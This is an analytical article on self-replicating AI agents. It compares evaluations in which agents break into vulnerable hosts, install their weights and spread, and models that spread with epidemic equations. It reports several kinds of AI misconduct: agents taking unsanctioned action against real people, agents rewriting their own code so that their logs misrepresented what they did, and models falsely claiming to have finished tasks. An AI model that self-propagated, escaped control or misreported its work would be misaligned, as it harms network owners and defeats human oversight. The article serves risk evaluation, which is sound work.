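# How realistic are the test networks used to measure self-spreading AI agents?

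## What a self-propagation test measures

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it run commands on a computer, read the output, keep notes and choose the next step. An agent self-propagates when it starts a copy of itself on each machine it breaks into, and each copy goes on to attack more machines. Evaluators test for this by releasing an agent into a closed network and counting the hosts (servers, workstations and connected devices) that end up running a copy. The count depends on the agent's skill, but also on how many hosts have a weakness, which hosts can reach each other and whether anyone is monitoring the network. It therefore overstates how far the agent would spread in a real network if the test network is easier to attack, and understates it if the test network is harder.

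Self-spreading programs are much older than language models. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself across a network and, unlike a virus, runs without attaching to another program. The Morris worm disrupted a large part of the early internet in 1988. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out that such a worm exploits a finite set of vulnerabilities its author chose when designing it, so defenders can stop it by patching them. WannaCry still caused disruption around the world even though a patch for the flaw it exploited had been out for months.

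An agent carries no fixed list. It inspects the host in front of it, composes an attack to suit what it finds, and revises the attack when an attempt fails. The agent that Guan and colleagues built even used three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training data ended, by reading the published advisories as it ran. This changes how anyone can predict the damage. For a worm with fixed exploits an inventory of the network nearly suffices, since the worm can take the hosts that have the flaw and lie within reach. Nobody can draw up that inventory for an agent, because nobody knows beforehand which weaknesses it will manage to use. Evaluators have to release it on something and watch. (Self-replicating prompts, which pass as text between AI email assistants, are a different thing and involve no takeover of a machine.)

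### Weakness, control, working copy

An evaluator can score each host at three stages: the agent finds a weakness, gains control, and starts a working copy of itself. To gain control, the agent usually gets a foothold that lets it run some commands, then obtains full administrative rights. To start a copy, it has to move its files to the host, install the software they depend on, and launch an instance that works by itself.

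Scores for the separate stages show where the spread stalled. In the 33-host network of Guan and colleagues, the agent on average found 31.3 vulnerabilities, took control of 23.1 hosts and replicated to 20.4 of them, so most of the loss came before it took control. The 20.4 hosts are 61.8% of the network. The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network that the agent exploited, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%; the higher figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities found. Both ratios are useful, but only the one divided by the number of hosts measures how much of the network the agent took control of.

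The definition of a working copy also varies. In the same experiment, the agent installed its own language model only on hosts with a graphics processor. Copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those hosts. These copies extended the agent's reach but could not have kept working without the hosts that ran the model. An evaluator who counts only self-sufficient copies would report fewer copies from the same run.

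### Simulated, emulated and live networks

A simulation represents the network as a table of hosts and connections, with no real computers to break into. A rule decides whether each attack succeeds, for example by giving an attack on host 14 a 0.3 probability of success. A laptop can run the simulation thousands of times, for networks of almost any size. But someone has to supply these probabilities, and the evaluator doesn't know them for a new agent.

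In an emulated network the hosts are virtual machines that run real operating systems and real services, so an attack works or fails for real technical reasons. The evaluator pays in hardware, building time and waiting. Someone must configure every host and decide what weakness, if any, it has, and the agent then attacks at its own pace. Guan and colleagues ran their network 15 times for seven days each, which comes to 105 days of network time for a single set-up. Emulated networks therefore tend to be small and the repetitions few. (The word "simulated" often covers them too: the same paper speaks of a "simulated corporate network" that consists of running virtual machines.)

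A live network is realistic because it has real users and defenders, but testing on one puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem in July 2026 during a routine cyber evaluation in which agents had access to the open internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Those agents were told to solve a security challenge, and losing track of agents told to spread would be worse. A live network also changes from day to day, so an evaluator could not repeat a run under the same conditions even with every owner's consent.

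For these reasons, evaluators usually compromise by emulating a network, so they must choose everything that a live network would have supplied.

### Capability test or forecast

How much those choices matter depends on whether the evaluator wants to test capability or forecast spread, since the same experiment can serve one purpose well and the other badly. A capability test establishes whether an agent can spread at all under favourable conditions. A forecast estimates how far the agent would get in a given kind of real network, such as a hospital's or a mid-sized firm's.

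Suppose an evaluator builds a network of 20 hosts and, to save time, gives every host a weakness of some common class. The agent takes over 15 of them. This is a sound capability test, because the agent repeatedly found weaknesses, gained control and started copies, and the planted weaknesses only saved it a long search through hosts that had none. But the result would be a poor forecast for an office where one host in ten has a weakness the agent could use. With the same skill, the agent would take over three quarters of those weak hosts, which is 7.5% of all hosts, so a forecast of 75% would be ten times too high. It would take over even fewer if the weak hosts could not reach one another. The test may also suggest that spread would sustain itself in the office when it would actually die out, because early spread can sustain itself only if the reproduction number R, the average number of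 new replicas each replica produces, is above one.

A similar dispute arose over an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices, with an AI worm planted on one. The worm ran on GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic had left the target machines accessible without a password, had told the programs to spread, and had launched them with its own testing software. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, likewise says that the complete replications occurred in simplified tests with some security steps removed.

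Some of Kurtzer's objections are more serious than others. The open access matters little in a test of whether a model can copy itself and get the copy running, though such a test then doesn't measure whether the model can break in. It matters far more to Anthropic's wider claim that a self-copying AI built on small models would double its number of devices every few days, because that rate depends on how many household devices are as open as the eight in the test. Telling the model to spread is normal in a capability test, which doesn't measure whether a model would try to spread unprompted. The objection about launching could be the most damaging, because if Anthropic's testing software started every copy, and not only the first, it did part of what the experiment was supposed to measure.

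Failure in an easy test network is a better guide to how an agent would perform on real networks than success is. An agent that cannot spread among weak, unguarded hosts is very unlikely to spread among patched, guarded ones. This inference assumes that the agent had a fair chance to show its ability, which depends partly on its harness. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 describes how two weeks of work on the harness around one leading model raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model.

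### Replication tests since 2023

The first systematic tests in this area set out to measure something broader than spread through a network. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) wrote *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* for ARC Evals, an evaluation organisation now called METR. The paper defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an AI system's ability to make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and harness on new systems, and change strategy when one fails. An agent could meet that definition by renting servers, without breaking into anything.

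The evaluators' twelve tasks ranged from searching a filesystem for a password to carrying out a complete phishing attack on a volunteer. The two closest to self-propagation were installing an open model on a rented server, using a cloud account the evaluators supplied, and writing a new language-model agent. No task put the agent in a network of hosts to compromise. Human overseers simulated the results of some actions, for example by answering phishing emails in the volunteer's place. When a model refused a step, they rewrote the refusal so that the run could continue, because they wanted to measure the model's ability regardless of its willingness.

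Four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues had chosen tasks they judged easier than replication in the wild, so they concluded only that these agents were far from capable of it. The results do not put an upper bound on the risk from the underlying models, because fine-tuning or a better harness could produce stronger agents. Kinniment and colleagues also thought the results offered little assurance about the next generation of models.

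AISI's 2025 replication benchmark, *RepliBench*, splits the problem into four capabilities: obtaining model weights, obtaining money or computing power, replicating onto new machines, and persisting there. Evaluators test each capability separately in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors where possible. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks, with 65 individual tasks according to AISI's announcement and 86 according to the abstract by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. One family, Recursive Replication, comes close to self-propagation. The agent must deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, and the evaluators check whether a copy can then do the same.

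Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 7% of the time has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Pass@10 is a fair score for a capability test, where one success proves the task is possible. A forecast should use the success rate per attempt, because on a guarded network every failed attempt takes time and may alert someone.

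Testing the parts separately also limits what a good score can prove. AISI argues that a model which cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate autonomously, but does not claim that a model which can do them all could replicate. For example, an agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four necessary steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. Failures do not always show inability either, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, and some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

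Scores have risen since then. AISI reported in December 2025 that, on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two frontier models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but they still struggled with the tasks closest to self-propagation, which are replicating onto new machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at that point. Its companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to.

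Those figures are now about a year old, and AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results in late November 2026. It did list progress on cyber ranges, which are networks of computers that mimic a target and that one agent must work through in a long sequence of steps. In the December 2025 report, models rarely got past the early steps of one such range. By early May 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from end to end. These ranges measure how far a single attacker gets into a network, and they don't require the agent to leave a working copy of itself anywhere. Other groups tested the whole chain in 2026, in which the agent breaks into a machine and starts a copy there. Palisade Research's agents copied themselves between computers in four countries, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.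 Tests by Guan and colleagues and by Anthropic followed, though Anthropic made the break-in easy.

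## The test networks used so far

Replication tests differ most in how much of the break-in they leave to the agent. Some researchers give the agent a machine it doesn't have to break into and measure only whether it can start a copy there. Palisade gave its agent one vulnerable server at a time, and Guan and colleagues gave theirs a whole network of vulnerable hosts. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has built networks that are harder to attack, with some defences and some services that have no vulnerabilities, but the agents in them don't have to copy themselves.

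### Machines the agent can already enter

Fudan researchers also used one of the simplest designs. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, disputed OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's assessments that their own models posed minimal risk of self-replication. The agent had to create a separate, running copy of itself on a device it already had access to, according to Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*. It logged in through an authentication service on the researchers' local network and started a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a small separate computer. It then moved its weights and harness into the container, installed the software they depended on, and started both. Each model had ten trials. More than ten models succeeded, some with only 14 billion parameters,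 small enough to run on a personal computer.

These agents copied their own weights, which earlier tests had not required. In the tests by METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the agent installed a small open model as a stand-in. This shows that the agent can set up a model on a new machine, but not that the machine could run the agent's own model. Fudan University also describes a copy that made a further copy, and an agent that replicated to a device with poor software tools, limited storage and a restricted network. It presents both as successful examples and gives no success rate. Since the agent had access from the start, the tests show that small models can complete the last stage of self-propagation, but not how often an agent would reach that stage on a machine it could not already access.

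Anthropic's Android test of October 2026 had more targets of the same open kind, eight in total, so it could show whether copies go on to make copies. In four of the five trials, the worm reached all eight devices and stopped because there were none left, so the result can't indicate how much further it would have spread. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 38% to 96%.

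### One weak web server at a time

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pan and colleagues reached a 70% success rate with one 32-billion-parameter model. In that earlier test, the agent already had access. Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, removed this access, so the agent had to break in first.

Most of their runs used two containers on one server with GPUs. The agent worked in one container, and the other ran a web application with a single planted vulnerability. The agent had to find the vulnerability, use it to get a login for the machine, gain full administrative rights, transfer a language model to the machine and start it. A run counted as a success if the new model answered queries, whether or not it could attack anything else.

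Across the experiment there were four such applications, each with a different class of weakness:

- a flawed hash check
- server-side template injection, in which the server runs a visitor's input as part of a page template
- SQL injection, in which it runs the input as a database command
- broken access control, in which it fails to check what a user may do

Air and colleagues describe each one as a low-difficulty instance. The table gives results against the application with the flawed hash check and excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

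| Model | Runs | Full control of the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 |

The headline result, a rise from 6% to 81% within a year, came from better work after the break-in. Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target in every run, but it got the model's weights onto the target in only 8 of 36. Opus 4.5 managed that in 32 of 37 runs but usually failed to get the model to respond. The target was too easy to show differences in hacking skill among the three Claude models, so the experiment mainly measured how well they could install and run a large model on an unfamiliar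 machine.

Air and colleagues also had the Claude models install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download, instead of copying themselves, because Claude's weights are on its developer's servers, out of the agent's reach. The same applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which succeeded in 12 of 36 runs. Estimates of spread shouldn't apply Opus 4.6's 81% success rate to the next generation, because the agent it installs runs on Qwen, which had a 19% success rate against the same target.

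Air and colleagues write that the small Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4 because both reached 33%, but the two models did different jobs in different harnesses. GPT-5.4 had to transfer about 119 gigabytes of weights for a model that ran on two high-end processors, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own smaller set of weights and needed one processor. With samples of this size, each true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to nearly 50%.

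Whether to count refusals depends on the purpose of the test. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 77 of 124. When every run is counted, the success rate falls to 15% for GPT-5.4, 7% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and about 72% for Opus 4.6. Excluding refusals makes sense in a capability test or in a forecast about an attacker who can reword the prompt until the model complies. It would inflate a forecast about an agent that receives the instruction once and can decline.

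Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could replicate again. They saved the state of a machine on which an agent had successfully replicated, loaded it as the new attacker, and had it attack an application with a different weakness. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 9% of runs at this second hop produced a working copy, as did 6% of the runs without a refusal at the third hop. Each hop started from a saved machine with a successful copy, so a failed run never ended the chain. In a variant where the copy itself had to launch the next attack, the same model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

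Air and colleagues ran the chain across four countries on rented virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, with no saved states and no human help after the first prompt. Qwen3.6-27B broke into three servers in turn, each with a different weakness, and left a working copy on each. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then they stopped it. This shows that a chain can run from end to end over the public internet, but one completed chain isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

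In both set-ups, the same name in the agent's prompt always led to the next target, so each copy had exactly one machine to attack. No copy could produce more than one other, however skilled the agent was, so the reproduction number R couldn't exceed 1. Palisade also released a worst-case simulator, which The Decoder mentions, and any faster growth in it must come from assumptions.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their applications had none of the protections a real deployment would have, such as web-application firewalls, limits on repeated requests and intrusion detection. Each application also stored a login for the underlying machine, which real web applications rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need further steps to get from the application to the operating system. Every target had the processors and disk space the model needed. The researchers think the main obstacle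 outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable processors, but they did not test that search. They call the copying that follows a break-in their main contribution, a claim their results can support.

### A flat network of 33 weak hosts

Guan and colleagues' network, FakeCorp, offered a choice of targets, which Palisade's design did not. Its 33 virtual machines ran several kinds of Linux and three versions of Windows Server, the oldest from 2008. The researchers planted at least one weakness on each machine. Some were published software flaws, and others were common mistakes such as default passwords and misconfigured services. Every machine could reach every other. The machines kept ordinary logs, but nobody acted on them, and no antivirus or other defensive software was running.

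The agent started on one compromised machine with no information about the network's layout, operating systems or weaknesses, so it had to scan the network and choose its own targets. Guan and colleagues required administrative rights, even though the agent could often have copied itself with fewer rights, because they wanted to test multi-step attacks. This requirement may have slightly lowered the number of copies.

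The agent sometimes rewrote its own code during a run, so its logs were no longer enough to prove that it had copied itself. Guan and colleagues ran separate checks from outside and inside each host, looking for signs of control and for a running agent. They counted a host only when the checks agreed with the logs. Any evaluator whose agent can alter its own records needs similar checks.

The number of hosts with a copy averaged 20.4 and varied somewhat between the 15 runs. The chain of copies was 5.1 generations long on average and reached seven generations in two runs. The agent spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. The number of compromised hosts rose at a steady rate at first, then levelled off as the agent ran short of easy targets.

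The agent identified the planted weakness in 82% of attempts but gained administrative rights in only 44%. Once it had control, it started a copy 88% of the time, using replication tools that Guan and colleagues had built for it. Clark (2026) estimated in *Import AI 467* that a full attack succeeds about 37% of the time, by multiplying rates of about 80%, 53% and 88%. His 53% is close to the paper's averages for each class of weakness, which give every host equal weight. The 44% rate over all attempts is lower because the agent made many failed attempts on hard hosts.

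Repeated attempts explain how an agent with these odds reached more than 60% of the network. If one attack works 37% of the time, two independent attacks on the same host succeed at least once in about 60% of cases. When one copy gave up on a host, another could try a different approach later. In FakeCorp, the agent lost only time when an attack failed, because nobody blocked the attacking machine or repaired the host it had been probing.

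The agent's own mistakes were the main limit on its spread. Guan and colleagues attribute 66% of failed exploitation attempts to faulty attack code or misused tools. In another 25%, the agent knew the type of weakness but couldn't find the component that had it. A better model would probably have compromised more of the same 33 hosts, but that result would have been even weaker evidence about real networks, where an attacker also has to find vulnerable hosts among secure ones and avoid detection.

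Fifteen runs are enough to make the average fairly precise. If the reported spread of ±3.2 hosts is a standard deviation, the long-run average for this agent on this network is probably between about 18.6 and 22.2 hosts. But all 15 runs used the same network design, FakeCorp, so they show how much the agent's results vary by chance there but not how they would change on another network. Three runs on each of five different networks would have given a less precise average but a better idea of how well it generalizes to other networks.

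Guan and colleagues call the density of weak hosts "artificial" and the flat layout a "worst-case scenario". They write that their results measure how well the agent reasons about realistic individual weaknesses, not whether it could find rare targets in a well-protected network or survive active monitoring. They also deliberately gave the agent no means of hiding, which didn't hinder it in FakeCorp but would reduce the measured spread in any network with defenders.

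The test setup also limits the claim that the worm runs on stolen computing power, because a shared pool of processors ran the language model during the 15 runs. Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the agent could install the model on a captured host. They say the pool may have made the worm appear to spread faster than it would for an attacker who starts with a single suitable machine.

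### Networks with defences, but without copying

Several of the Fudan researchers who worked on self-replication also helped to build a more demanding set of networks. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe eight company-like networks with 156 internal hosts in total, about 20 each. They restricted which hosts could reach each other, so an agent had to work its way inward through machines it had already taken. They also included services with no vulnerability, because in a real attack most exploitable hosts aren't obvious at once. Some networks also had antivirus software, decoy hosts to attract intruders, or an operator who reacted to suspicious behaviour.

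Six AI systems attempted the tasks with the same prompts and the same step limit. The best, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading control from an entry point to further hosts, and 16.1% of separate tasks that involved finding and exploiting weaknesses in real web applications. Results varied between repeated runs. The systems often failed in attacks that needed several steps, and they set off decoys and left warning signs that a defender could have used.

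Results from AgentCyberRange and FakeCorp are hard to compare directly. A small open model took control of 70% of the hosts in FakeCorp, while a much stronger model completed under a third of the tasks in AgentCyberRange. The difference between the networks probably explains part of this gap, but the tests differ in other ways too. The agent in FakeCorp had a week, and its copies could share passwords and retry hosts after failed attacks. The systems in AgentCyberRange had a step limit and made no copies. Completing a task may also not be the same as controlling a host.

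In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same agent on the same targets with and without hints. For the internal tasks, the most detailed hints described the network's layout and its vulnerabilities, and they raised GPT-5.5's score from 31.7% to 46.3%. On the web tasks, hints about the location and type of the weaknesses raised it from 16.1% to 33.0%. These gains show how much having to search had lowered the scores. An evaluator who names the target in the prompt, or plants a weakness on every host, reduces the searching an agent must do and so inflates the result. GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of the internal tasks after receiving the hints, so search was not the only obstacle.

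AgentCyberRange cannot show whether an agent would spread, because the agent never had to install a model or start a copy. It demonstrates that researchers can build restricted layouts, sound services and some active defence into a test that still resets between runs and scores them automatically.

### The designs compared

The table sets Palisade's two set-ups apart because they differ in layout and in the number of runs.

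| | Guan and colleagues | Air and colleagues, one target | Air and colleagues, chain | Liu and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 33 | 1 target | 3 targets in three countries | 156 in 8 networks | 8, including the first |
| Exploitable share | 100% | 100% | 100% | Some services had no weakness | 100%, with no password |
| Layout | Flat | One link | A line, one target per copy | Layered, with restricted reach | — |
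| Defenders | None | None | None | In some networks | Some security steps removed |
| Where the model ran | Shared pool of processors | Agent's machine (Qwen) or developer's servers (Claude, GPT) | On each captured host | Developer's servers (GPT-5.5) | — |
| Internet | None; stored software packages only | Some agents downloaded weights | Yes | Isolated networks | — |
| Time | 7 days | 30 to 60 minutes per replication | 2 h 41 min, then stopped | Limited number of steps | — |
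| Runs | 15 | 36 (Opus 4.6) | 1 completed chain | 3 per system | 5 |
| Result | Control of 23.1 hosts and copies on 20.4, on average | Working copy in 81% of runs | Working copy on all 3 targets | 31.7% of internal tasks; no copying | All 8 reached in 4 runs |

Every target was exploitable in the tests that included copying, and the one test with restricted layouts and defenders did not include it. None of the tests therefore measured replication under the conditions that would slow it most.

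The designs also determined where attacks failed. Palisade made the break-in easy but left the agent to install the model itself, so most failures came after it had gained control. In FakeCorp the break-in was harder but the agent had ready-made replication tools, so most failures came before it gained control. Combining the better figure from each experiment would therefore overstate how often attacks produce a copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control in 64% of its runs at Palisade, and the FakeCorp agent turned 88% of its captured hosts into copies. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of 56%, but the measured rate at Palisade was 19%, and Clark's estimate for FakeCorp is 37%.

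### Critics and replies

Outside experts have disagreed more about how much the measurements matter than about the measurements themselves. Michał Woźniak, an independent cybersecurity expert, said he would not lose sleep over the Palisade paper, according to *AI can hack computers and clone itself*, an article on the AI-run news site The Slop. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* accepted that agents now have the capability. Overall, the Live Science article treats Palisade's work as revealing more about the development of AI hacking tools than about AI systems escaping on their own. It also cites a September 2025 preprint, which argues that the ability to copy itself doesn't make a system dangerous, and that its autonomy, goals, persistence and access to tools and networks matter far more.

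Palisade's design is compatible with all of these views. Air and colleagues told the agent to break in and replicate, and they say they measured whether it could do so, not whether it would choose to. Their claim that self-replication is "no longer hypothetical" therefore holds for an instructed agent facing a weak server with enough computing power. Their argument that agents could make copies faster than human defenders could find and remove them is weaker. Their figure of 30 to 60 minutes per replication excludes the search for a target, since the agent knew where to go. A forecast would also have to include the time lost in failed attempts, and in Palisade's tests most attempts failed for every model except Opus 4.6.

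Guan and colleagues' worm drew a more worried response. Scientific American quoted one expert who called the research a "wake-up call", and noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. Guan and colleagues anticipated the objection that their network was too easy. They argue that the network's limits reflect how mature this prototype is and do not limit the class of threat it represents. They say their core finding is that generated reasoning, self-replication and stolen computing power combine into a self-sustaining process, and they consider this finding independent of the current model's ability.

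Parts of that reply are well supported. An agent running on a downloadable model has no provider that could cut it off, in any network. The agent also showed that it can adapt, by exploiting many kinds of weakness on several operating systems, and adding secure hosts around the vulnerable ones would not undo that. The planned release of the test environment should let other researchers check both points with their own agents.

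Guan and colleagues suggest that a worm which acts on new vulnerability reports within days could move faster than most organisations can patch. The FakeCorp runs showed that the agent could use recent reports, but not that it could outrun defenders, because nobody patched anything during the seven days of a run. Even then, the agent took about five days to reach half of a network in which every host was vulnerable. A test of the claim would have to include someone applying patches while the agent was spreading.

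"Self-sustaining" is the most doubtful part of the reply, because whether an agent can sustain itself also depends on the network. A copy in FakeCorp could attack any other host, and every host had a weakness. Under those conditions, even an agent that fails in most of its attempts can keep producing copies until it runs short of targets. The same agent's R could fall below 1 on a network where few hosts are weak, or where defenders remove copies within a day. A more capable model might overcome this, as Guan and colleagues expect, but their experiment didn't test that prediction.

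## Estimating spread from success on single hosts

An evaluator can estimate R for an untested network by combining an agent's success rate on single hosts with a few facts about the network. The method comes from epidemiology. Security researchers used it to analyse several large worm outbreaks in the early 2000s, and their results show where it works and fails.

### The epidemic equation

Suppose a network has N vulnerable hosts and a worm is running on I of them. Each copy attacks hosts at random, and while nearly all the vulnerable hosts are still free, one copy takes over β of them per hour. The number of infected hosts then grows at this rate:

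dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

The left side is the change in I per hour. On the right, βI is the number of hosts that all the copies would take over per hour if none of their targets already had the worm. The bracket is the share of vulnerable hosts that don't yet have the worm, which corrects for attacks wasted on hosts that do.

At the start the bracket is close to 1, so growth is exponential and the number of copies doubles every 0.69/β hours. Once the worm has half of the vulnerable hosts, each copy infects new ones at half its original rate. That rate keeps falling as free hosts run out, so the number of copies follows an S-shaped curve over time.

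*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) applied this equation to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, and listed the simplifications the equation needs. Every copy must attack at the same constant rate, whatever its processor or connection, and choose its targets completely at random. N must stay fixed, and nobody can patch or clean a host while the worm is spreading. Any host must also be able to attack any other, as in a flat network.

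### Fits to Code Red and Slammer

Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the number of attacks per hour that one site recorded on 19 July 2001. The best fit had β = 1.8, so early in the outbreak each infected server found about 1.8 others per hour and the number of copies doubled roughly every 23 minutes. They considered the match a reasonable first approximation.

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to, and started again on 1 August. This time the best fit had β = 0.7. The worm's code was the same, so Staniford and colleagues inferred from the growth rate that a little under 40% as many servers were vulnerable as before. They did not count patched servers, but their estimate agrees with Microsoft's report of over a million patch downloads by then. This is the most useful result from Code Red for anyone designing a test network, because it indicates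 that the same attacker's growth rate falls in proportion to the number of vulnerable hosts.

The equation did worse at the end of the first day. Attacks fell in the last hours before midnight, but the equation has no term that could make them fall. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, proposed that people were patching, cleaning and disconnecting servers, and that the worm's own traffic was overloading some internet routers, which slowed its search for targets. More than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected computers had stopped attacking before midnight.

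When Zou and colleagues added both effects, their model reproduced the decline. Staniford and colleagues had concluded that by early evening Code Red had infected almost every vulnerable server online, but Zou and colleagues estimated about 60%. Their figure is also an estimate from a model, not a count. They chose five parameters to match the data, and a model with that many adjustable parameters can match many curves. Still, two models can both fit the early rise but differ widely in the final extent, so a good fit to early growth is weak evidence about where the spread will stop.

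Slammer, a worm that attacked database servers in January 2003, departed from the equation for a different reason. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes. The equation fitted extremely well at first, but the number of attacks levelled off abruptly before defenders had reacted. The copies had filled the available network connections, so new copies could add few attacks.

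In both outbreaks, the equation described early growth well but overestimated later spread. Researchers also had to measure β from the outbreaks themselves. To forecast an agent's spread, an evaluator needs a value for β beforehand and has to allow for defenders who remove copies.

### Removal and the threshold

Suppose defenders remove a fraction γ of the running copies per hour. A copy then lasts 1/γ hours on average, which is its lifetime L, and the equation becomes:

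dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Early on, when I/N is close to zero, the right side is (β − γ)I. The number of copies grows if β is larger than γ and shrinks if β is smaller. The ratio β/γ, which equals βL, is the reproduction number R. For example, a replica that produces 0.2 new replicas per day and lasts four days produces 0.8 on average, so each generation is smaller than the last and the spread dies out.

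The threshold is R = 1 whether or not defenders also fix the vulnerability in the hosts they clean, but what happens above it differs. The equation assumes that cleaned hosts can be infected again. With R = 1.5, the worm would then level off with a third of the vulnerable hosts infected at any one time. If cleaned hosts were immune, the same worm would infect about 58% of the vulnerable hosts in total and then disappear. Zou and colleagues considered immunity more realistic for a worm with one exploit, because people usually patch a computer when they clean it. But an agent can look for another way in, and Guan and colleagues expect surviving replicas to retake cleaned hosts.

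Nobody removed copies in FakeCorp, so γ was zero and the threshold did not apply. Spread could slow but never reverse. An evaluator can use such a test to estimate β, but needs another source for L to calculate R.

### A formula for agents

For an agent, β depends partly on the agent and partly on the network. Suppose a replica makes one attempt every τ hours, each time on a host it picks at random from those it can reach. A fraction s of these hosts is exploitable, and an attempt on an exploitable host yields a new replica with probability p. Each attempt therefore produces s·p new replicas on average, which makes β equal to s·p/τ. Multiplying by the lifetime L gives:

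R = s·p·L/τ

L/τ is simply the number of attempts a replica makes before someone removes it.

Code Red offers a rough check on the expression for β. Each copy ran 99 attacks in parallel and waited up to 21 seconds for an answer, or about 17,000 attempts per hour if most addresses never replied. For each copy to infect 1.8 servers per hour, about one in 9,400 addresses had to be a vulnerable server. Across the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, that would be about 460,000 servers, which is plausible because the worm infected more than 359,000 on the first day. Code Red could spread among such rare targets because it made attempts so quickly. An agent that needs hours for each attempt depends much more on the share of hosts it can exploit.

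For the FakeCorp agent, p is the rate of gaining control times the rate of then starting a copy: 0.44 × 0.88, or about 0.39. Guan and colleagues did not measure how long a replica survives on a defended network. L/τ would be 14 if a replica survived for a week and made two attempts a day. A week is not an extreme assumption, since Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. With that value, R is 1 × 0.39 × 14, or about 5.4, when every host is exploitable, and about 0.54 when one host in ten is.

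The same agent would therefore spread rapidly in the first network and die out in the second. On these assumptions, R exceeds 1 when more than about 18% of hosts are exploitable. The table shows how R changes with the exploitable share and the assumed number of attempts, with p fixed at 0.39.

| Exploitable share | 6 attempts per lifetime | 14 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 19 |
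| 50% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.97 |

Spread can continue even when only a small share of hosts is exploitable. A replica that survives long enough to make 50 attempts could sustain the spread on a network where one host in ten is exploitable. A faster model would have the same effect as a longer lifetime, because both increase the number of attempts.

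The value of p is uncertain, but less so than the assumed number of attempts. Guan and colleagues report success in 44% of attempts, but their results for individual hosts add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. Averaging the success rates of the individual hosts gives 48%. This average suits R better because R describes early spread, before the easy hosts are gone and the replicas are left failing repeatedly on the hard ones. Using 34% or 48% instead of 44% still leaves R above 1 when every host is exploitable (4.2 or 5.9) and below 1 when one in ten is (0.42 or 0.59).

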